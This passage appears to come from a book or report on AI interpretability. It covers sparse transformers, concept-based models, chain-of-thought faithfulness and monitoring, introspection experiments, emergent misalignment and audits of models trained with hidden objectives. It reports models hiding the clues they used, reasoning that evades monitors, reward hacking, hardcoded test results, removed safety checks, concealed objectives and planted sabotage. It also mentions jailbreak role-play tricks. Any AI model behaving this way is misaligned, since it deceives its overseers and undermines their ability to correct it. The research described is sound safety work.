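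A circuit's small size is only a proxy for whether people understand it. A stronger test is whether researchers can use the circuit to predict something nobody has yet observed, and they did so with a circuit that determines whether a list in Python needs one closing square bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, and a later attention head treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave off the second closing bracket if the list was long enough, and the full model, with nothing disabled, did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

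The circuits are less self-contained than they appear in the diagrams. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine, and some of its nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They say their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the disabled activations with values from other texts instead of averages.

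### The price in computing power

If the total number of weights stays the same and more of them are zero, circuits get smaller but the model predicts code less well. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same and the model gets larger, circuits get smaller and the model predicts code better, since the allowed connections can go in more places. The researchers had trouble extending this result beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

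Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's weights are scattered among zeros. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but never close it, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

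The researchers hope to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model and added "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other before each layer. Training rewarded accurate predictions when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. The researchers then took code with an opening double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quotation type" signal to what it would have been for a single mark. They translated this change across the bridge, and the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used models with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

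A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models. This would be useful because a circuit explains one task, while the explanation of a weight should hold wherever the model uses it. But the models were still small and expensive to train.

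### Steerling's 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs left most of the network alone and made the last step readable, which takes less compute. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has eight billion weights, far more than any of the sparse models. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, according to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026).

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs built it. The team first used language models to compile a list of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics to tones of voice, and to label the training text with them. During training, Steerling had to predict these labels as well as missing words. Just before the output, the model divides its activations into a part made of named concepts, a part made of unnamed concepts that it has learned for itself, and a remainder.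 The score for each possible next word is then a plain sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the text is "The striker scored a" and the model gives "goal" a score of 9.0. That score might consist of 5.2 from the concept "football", 1.1 from other named concepts, 2.0 from unnamed ones and 0.7 from the remainder. A user who wants less football can reduce that concept's contribution without retraining the model.

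The sum is exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were useless. The error nodes in Anthropic's graphs guaranteed an exact match in the same way. To make the model rely on the concepts, training penalises a large remainder and sometimes removes part of it at random.

Madsen and colleagues measure success by the share of the score that comes from concepts, but they count named and unnamed concepts together. A model could therefore do very well even if most of its output came from unnamed concepts. The names may also be incomplete. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender because that helps the model predict words, a problem called concept leakage. Turning down the "sports" concept would change the output by the predicted amount, but the label would still mislead the user. To counter this,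 training sometimes replaces the model's own concept values with the correct labels, which carry no extra information.

A forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, raises the broader objection that training a model on concept labels could make it look readable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. Steerling's design partly answers this, since whatever a concept contributes to the sum affects the score, but it doesn't explain why the concept was active. The concept module contains about 4 percent of the weights, and the rest belong to a transformer that nobody has made readable. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the entire model.

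This more modest kind of readability reduces performance far less. Madsen and colleagues trained families of models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and report a small penalty that did not grow with size. Steerling's average score on standard tests was within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its loss on unseen text was within 0.11 nats of the team's prediction from the smaller models. (A difference of 0.11 nats changes the average probability of the right word by roughly a tenth.) This last result shows that the team could predict how training would go, but it does not measure how much better the model would have been without its concepts.

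The report also claims that models became more readable as they grew. On three of the four measures behind that claim, larger models mostly got better at what training rewarded, such as predicting the concept labels. The fourth is more interesting because training didn't target it directly. A language model judged whether the words each concept makes more likely fit the concept's name, and the fit improved with size. All these results come from the company that makes the model.

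### Designed form, learned content

These models fall at different points between the symbolic and emergent systems that Vernon and colleagues described. The CORELS lists are close to the symbolic end, because training could only select and order conditions that people had already defined. The rule about people aged 21 and 22, for example, could appear only because Angelino and colleagues had replaced ProPublica's broad age groups with finer ones for young adults before training. The sparse transformers are still emergent, because their designers fixed little more than the number of connections. Training produced a neuron that detects quotation marks, which nobody had specified, and researchers had to work out afterwards what it did.

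A fixed vocabulary makes it harder for a model to discover anything its designers hadn't thought of. Rudin doubts that this matters much, since a pattern strong enough to help an opaque model might also turn up in a readable one flexible enough to fit the data. That is plausible for court records, where a few variables seem to contain most of the useful information, but much less so for chess, where existing human concepts did not account for AlphaZero's later layers.

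Steerling has both named and unnamed concepts. Its designers supplied the named ones, and training determined what activates them. The unnamed ones arose without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of unnamed concepts that people can recognise, including one for British spelling, one for the word "you" in six languages and one for corrupted text characters. People had to work out what these meant after training, as they do with the features in a sparse dictionary.

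## Reasoning models that explain themselves in writing

Steerling gives its users a list of concepts with scores, while a reasoning model writes out its working in ordinary sentences before it answers. This brings the reasoning model closer than any system described so far to Ronald Brachman's demand that a machine explain what it is doing and why.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought, and many treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also regarded them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. A chain of thought explains an answer if the model used it to reach that answer. But a model can also reach its answer first and then write a justification for it, and a reader may not be able to tell which happened.

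### Why models think in writing

Chains of thought started as a prompting technique, after language models were found to solve more problems when the prompt told them to think aloud. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, gives a reason to be wary of such text. Developers train models to produce output that looks helpful and harmless, and this training affects reasoning written in response to a prompt as it does any other output.

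Reasoning models get further training through reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the model attempts a maths problem eight times, writing out its working each time, and a program checks only the final answers. If three are right, training makes the text of those three attempts more likely and the text of the other five less likely. Training therefore shapes the working only according to whether it leads to right answers, and Korbak and colleagues compare it in this respect to the activations inside the network. As a result, the working may contain things that training discourages in the answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

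Written working helps a transformer because, while the model computes one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it down and reads it again. Suppose a model has four layers, each layer can do one arithmetic operation, and a problem takes ten operations in a row. The model runs out of layers after the fourth operation, so it has to write down the result then, and again after the eighth.

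Real models have many more layers and can do short calculations without writing them out, but a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model needs its chain of thought as working memory for any sufficiently difficult task. They also expect people to be able to read it by default, because the model learned to use words from human writing. They don't claim that all the relevant reasoning will appear there. On an easy task, the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, just as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 didn't reflect how it added 36 and 59.

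### Planted clues

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether chains of thought mention what determined the answer. It published results in the system cards, or technical reports, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes and repeats the test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025).

Anthropic's researchers gave a model questions that were too hard for it, together with a clue to the answer. One clue was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, that the correct answer was A, and that it could decide whether to use this information. Other clues were grading code that accepted only A, invented metadata that listed A as the answer, and a remark that a Stanford professor favoured A. If the model then answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue. The researchers checked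 whether the model mentioned the clue in its chain of thought, and often it did not.

METR got the same results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within the margin of error, but objected to one step in the argument. The questions were multiple choice, so if there are four options, a model that ignores the clue and guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and the test will then count it as hiding a clue it never used. Anthropic tried to correct for guessing in later research, though METR thinks the correction may not always work.

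*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that leaving something out is not the same as giving a false account. A network does many things in parallel, so any description in sentences has to omit most of them. That is true, but some omissions matter more than others, and if a model copied its answer from the grading code, a reader needs to know that most.

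### Clues that take some working out

METR suspected that the clues were so easy that a model had no need to write about them. To test this, it replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical, and kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder clues, in a program's change log, gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of placeholder Latin.

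METR measured a clue's difficulty by giving each model 100 variations of it and asking what answer each one pointed to, without letting the model think in writing. METR classed a clue as trivial if the model was right at least 99 percent of the time, and as requiring a chain of thought if the model was right at most 1 percent of the time. The three types of clue METR copied from Anthropic (grading code, metadata and professor) were trivial for every model.

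When models needed to write out their steps to use a clue, they nearly always did. METR examined 21,272 such attempts and found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This finding depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR illustrates it with an imaginary model that receives the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because all the steps are there. Real models did not reliably meet the stricter rule, which requires them to acknowledge using the clue, even when the clues were complex. A reader could therefore follow how a model arrived at 23 and still be misled about where the sum came from, as could the applicant in Vienna if a credit agency's system explained itself to her this way.

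METR cares more about whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the maths problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had really solved the problem. o3 detected 99.3 percent of the attempts that used a clue, and did almost as well with trivial clues. It wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the attempts that used no clue. If one attempt in a thousand used a clue, there would be about 38 false alarms for every real case. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

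The test conditions may also have made the models seem more open about their reasoning than they usually are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 percent of the time, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made them mention the clues unusually often. The results held up under modest attempts to get the models to disguise their reasoning. Even so, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a monitor may fail even when a model needs the written reasoning to complete its task.

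### A readable record that may not last

Korbak and colleagues want developers to use chains of thought for monitoring, but they call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers train models today. With much more reinforcement learning, the text could drift from ordinary English, since a right answer earns the same reward even if the model reasons in a private shorthand. Developers might also reward the text directly for being brief or inoffensive, and the model could learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it reaches its answers. Some of this pressure exists even if developers reward only the answers, because largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. New architectures could remove the need for text by letting a model do long chains of reasoning in its activations.

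They make no recommendation on whether companies should show customers the chains of thought. Customers could report problems they noticed, but companies would then have a legal and commercial motive to train the text to look safe. Displaying the reasoning could therefore make it less faithful, which is awkward for transparency as IBM and others have marketed it.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to check whether chains of thought are deteriorating. A capable language model scores them for legibility and coverage. The scores should show when the text is becoming harder to follow, though a well-written rationalisation would presumably score well too.

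OpenAI has since reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra better behaved than Sol. It still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal, and it concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

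### Asking a model about its own state

A chain of thought could be faithful simply because the model used it to reach its answer. A model needs some access to its own internal state to report accurately on anything it did without writing it down. Conversation alone can't show whether a model has such access, because its training data are full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them.

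Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got round this by planting the thought himself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that first appeared in 2025, recorded a model's activations when the prompt was "Tell me about dust", for example, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, is a list of numbers that stands for dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, replaced the activations h in one layer with

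h + s · v

where s is the strength of the injection, and asked whether it noticed anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. It also had to report the thought before using the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the commercial models claimed to detect something in none of 100 trials. (Zero in 100 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.)

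The successes are unlikely to be luck, because the false-alarm rate is low. Lindsey also checked whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes. He injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought because the injection made it more likely to talk about dust. To test this, he told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust without claiming a detection. It still detected 18 percent of the injections.

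But the model usually failed, and some failures were strange. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied that it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

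In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and the model described it as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on those activations, which is evidence of some real access to them. But the second account was false, because Lindsey had planted both the word and the "intention".

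Later studies suggest that models are better at detecting a change in their internal state than at identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. These could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also found moderate detection rates, with no false alarms. The ability was strongest in models trained to act as assistants, so it seems to come more from that later training than from learning to predict text. Detection alone isn't enough for an explanation, which has to get the content right.

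### The part of the network a model can talk about

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations on which a model's reports depend. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output, now or later in the text, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

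Here h is the list of activations in the layer, and h(final) is the list in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Multiplying h by J and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model more likely to say on average, even if it doesn't say them in this case.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared among the top words in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the top-ranked one 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

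The method selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so some link with its reports is built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran another test with concepts they had extracted by subtraction, as Lindsey did. They split each concept into a part made of the selected directions, which contained only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Then they asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and name it. Swapping the small part for that of another sport put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder at equal strength did so in only 5 percent.

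The model still uses much of the information it can't report. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of its activations that it can report.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
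| Say whether an inserted French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model reported that the passage was in French and went on writing it in Spanish. The report and the choice of language evidently had different causes. Haiku's mistake about carrying the 1 may have a similar explanation, although Gurnee and colleagues studied newer models. If so, a model may be able to report the results of its silent steps but not how it got them. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 and then 42 appeared among the top words on the way to 49.

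Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest sayable directions from a model's activations at each token. The model could still judge a text's sentiment or pick out a fact from it, but in the most severe version of the experiment its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on maths word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the written working replaced the missing activations, which fits the claim by Korbak and colleagues that written reasoning serves as working memory.

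The method is approximate, and its basic form can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. The experiments also come from Anthropic and concern its own models.

### Comparing the text with the circuit

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to automatically check written reasoning against the model's internal mechanism in the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Because tracing a circuit for every token would take too much computing power, their program selects a few tokens in each sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces how these tokens affect one another, using the method of Ameisen and colleagues, and condenses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers. It makes a second list for each sentence from the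 model's average activations in one layer. The program then compares how the sentences relate to one another in each set of lists, and labels the reasoning unfaithful if the two patterns differ too much.

Its verdicts matched human labels in 69 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the set of questions. The verdicts of a language model that judged only the text matched in 53 to 74 percent.

The labels are a weak standard because people assigned them by looking for observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer chosen beforehand, and nobody knows which chains of thought matched the model's mechanism. The program also learned from such labels which differences to treat as suspicious. Its results are good evidence that circuits help predict what human readers will object to, which is useful but different from predicting whether a chain of thought is faithful. A warning from the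 program also doesn't show what the model did instead.

### Tests that an unfaithful report would fail

A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to. He therefore also requires the description to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This dependence must run inside the network, not through words the model has already written. He further requires the model to register its own state before reporting it, but concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of this.

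To explain an answer, a report must also describe a state that helped to produce it. One could test this with METR's clue, 7 + 8 × 2. Suppose the chain of thought contains the line "8 times 2 is 16" and ends with 23. A researcher can change the 16 to 17 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 24, the model was using that line. If it stays at 23, the model may already have had its answer or may have corrected the error, so this result needs a follow-up test.

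The researcher can also delete the clue. If the model can then no longer find the answer, the clue was necessary, and a chain of thought in which the model attributes the answer to a dream is unfaithful about its source, even if the arithmetic is correct. Researchers can detect omissions this way, which they can't do by editing the written steps.

For steps that the model never wrote down, the researcher has to change the activations and check how both the answer and the report change. If a model says it answered 8 because it was thinking of a spider, swapping "spider" for "ant" in its activations should make it answer 6 and name the ant. The Spanish passage fails this kind of test because the swap changed what the model reported but not the language it wrote in.

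The only one of these tests that customers can run themselves is removing a suspected influence from the prompt and asking again, preferably several times because answers vary from run to run.

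## Tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause inside a model

Removing a suspected influence from the prompt won't help if the influence came from training. Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment.

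According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the model seems to have learned something from the fact that the assistant gave it to a user who hadn't asked for it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They gave each model 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

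Wang and colleagues also found the effect with reinforcement learning, where a grader gave wrong answers a higher score. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that the model already represented the malicious behaviour and that training only had to bring it out.

### Comparing the model before and after

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse dictionary with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. For each feature i they calculated

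Δᵢ = average aᵢ after fine-tuning − average aᵢ before fine-tuning

where aᵢ is the feature's strength and the averages cover the 44 prompts. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.

To find out which of these features affected the model's behaviour, they used a method called steering, adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations, as Lindsey did to plant a thought. A positive multiple strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Steering too strongly makes any model incoherent, so they limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10 percent. They found ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when weakened.

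The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responds to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. Many of the other nine concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes a nasty character more active, because that makes insecure code more likely, and the character's other habits then appear too. The change in the toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

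The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had apparently suppressed the broader misalignment without undoing what the model had learned about writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its normal level even after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the 120 examples took.

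This repair is useful to developers, but it doesn't support the persona explanation in particular, because a little good training might help no matter what caused the trouble.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the behaviour to narrow fine-tuning that erodes the model's safety training. If erosion were the only cause, fine-tuning should not misalign a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It began with a misalignment score of 7 percent, confined to a few narrow areas, and after fine-tuning on bad advice it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. This is good evidence that erosion is not the only cause. Safety training may still give some protection, because in the reinforcement learning experiments the models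 without it became substantially more misaligned.

There may also be no single cause. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved quite as any one feature would predict. Wang and colleagues concede that their understanding is limited and that tracing the circuits may be necessary. Their interventions show that changing these features can increase or reduce the misbehaviour, but not how training on code strengthened the features.

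Researchers could also find such a control without a dictionary. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Anna Soligo and others, who found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations during harmless answers from those during harmful ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models improved them. The dictionary gave researchers a possible interpretation of the direction.

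A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses the before-and-after comparison to look for the training data responsible. Fine-tuning on medical advice strengthens medical features whether the advice is good or bad, so the method cancels out shifts that come only from the subject. The researchers take the 200 features in each subject with the largest remaining increase, then choose among them by hand, giving priority to those whose labels mention things like toxic content, manipulation or mockery. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could miss a cause whose label looks innocent.

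### Warnings that the 44 prompts missed

The misbehaviour was already known when Wang and colleagues looked inside the model, but two of their results suggest that the feature could also have served as a warning.

In the first, they mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active with only 5 percent bad examples, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment. The score didn't rise until 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad.

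In the second result, a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active than a comparison model's. On other tests it was more deceptive, for example confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have, and more willing to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task. A developer who relied on the 44 prompts would have missed this behaviour. But the tests that found it also examined the model's outputs, not its internals, so the feature was at most a reason to run them.

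Wang and colleagues had selected the feature for its effect on a kind of misbehaviour they already knew about. To see how well they could have done without that knowledge, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 labels might well have become suspicious, but would have had to decide what behaviour to look for before testing the suspicion by steering.

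Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. The misbehaviour was obvious, and they compared models before and after a brief, narrow round of training. A developer looking for an unknown fault in a new model would have a harder job.

### A hidden objective

Researchers can make the search more realistic by planting a fault and not telling the investigators what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of its reward model, the program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

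According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used sparse dictionaries to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. The success was not due to the features alone, however. In a later discussion on LessWrong, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds training texts by their meaning, had turned out to be a good alternative in the same exercise. He concluded that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had realised. Customers couldn't use semantic search either, since developers seldom hand over their training data.

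Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. In one successful attempt, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. Both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to success. The researchers developed the agent on this task, so it may succeed less often on new ones.

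Anthropic has since published an open copy of the experiment, based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Simple tests that did not look inside the model failed to uncover the objective, but a dictionary trained on the original Llama contained a feature related to reinforcement learning that was active in the altered model. That is a valuable hint for an auditor, who would still have to work out what the model had learned about reinforcement learning and how that affected its behaviour.

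### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing tools on one planted objective is not enough to show which ones work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark by planting 14 kinds of behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to reveal it. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models.

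The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 attempts for each model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
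| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model. Text completion has the model continue raw text without the chat format. The second tool has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer. For each tool, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat.

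Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time. It probably prompts these models to produce text like the documents that gave them the behaviour. If so, the best outside tool works rather like a search of the training data, but doesn't require access to it.

Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They made hardly any difference on models trained on conversations, and with the stronger training against confession they did slightly worse than chat alone.

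Sparse dictionaries helped little overall, but they were useful in one case. Using chat alone, the agent identified a model's scepticism of AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. With a dictionary, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects, and succeeded in eight. But two of the outside tools succeeded in 15. In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped the agent discover this. When the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue.

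Sometimes the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The dictionary showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have done more with the same tool, so the benchmark measures the agent as well as the tools. The dictionary analysis also covered only 50 generic prompts, so it could miss behaviour that appears only in special circumstances.

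The benchmark doesn't penalise false accusations, since nine of the ten guesses can be wrong. A smaller test in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent flagged neither of them, and identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

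### A simple probe beats the dictionary

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile tested sparse dictionaries on a task with a clear right answer. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to detect prompts in which a user intends harm. They compared a linear probe on a whole layer's activations, like the probes used on AlphaZero, with probes that used only a few dictionary features.

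The researchers made the task harder by disguising some of the prompts. Some harmful requests used role play or other tricks meant to get round safety training, while some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. The researchers trained the probes on some of these tricks and tested them on others. They expected the features to do better on the unfamiliar tricks, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

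Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar tricks. It scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9 percent of the time. A probe with a single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One with about 20 features classified familiar kinds of prompt well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

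Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, it performed almost as well as a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but measurably worse for new ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a more basic failure. They used artificial data whose true features they knew, and the dictionaries recovered only 9 percent of those features.

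The features did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such faults about as well with simpler methods.

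Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse dictionaries a lower priority but keep the dictionaries as a tool. Marks objected to part of their reasoning. He argued that even a dictionary that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not make a better detector of harmful intent, so the test is weak evidence of how good the dictionaries are. Another participant added that a model's own concept may differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts. A linear probe learns the people's concept directly from the labels, while a dictionary might correctly capture the model's.

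Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that the decision was based on several failures, not just this test. He also thought a large gap on a task people care about counted against dictionaries, whatever its cause.

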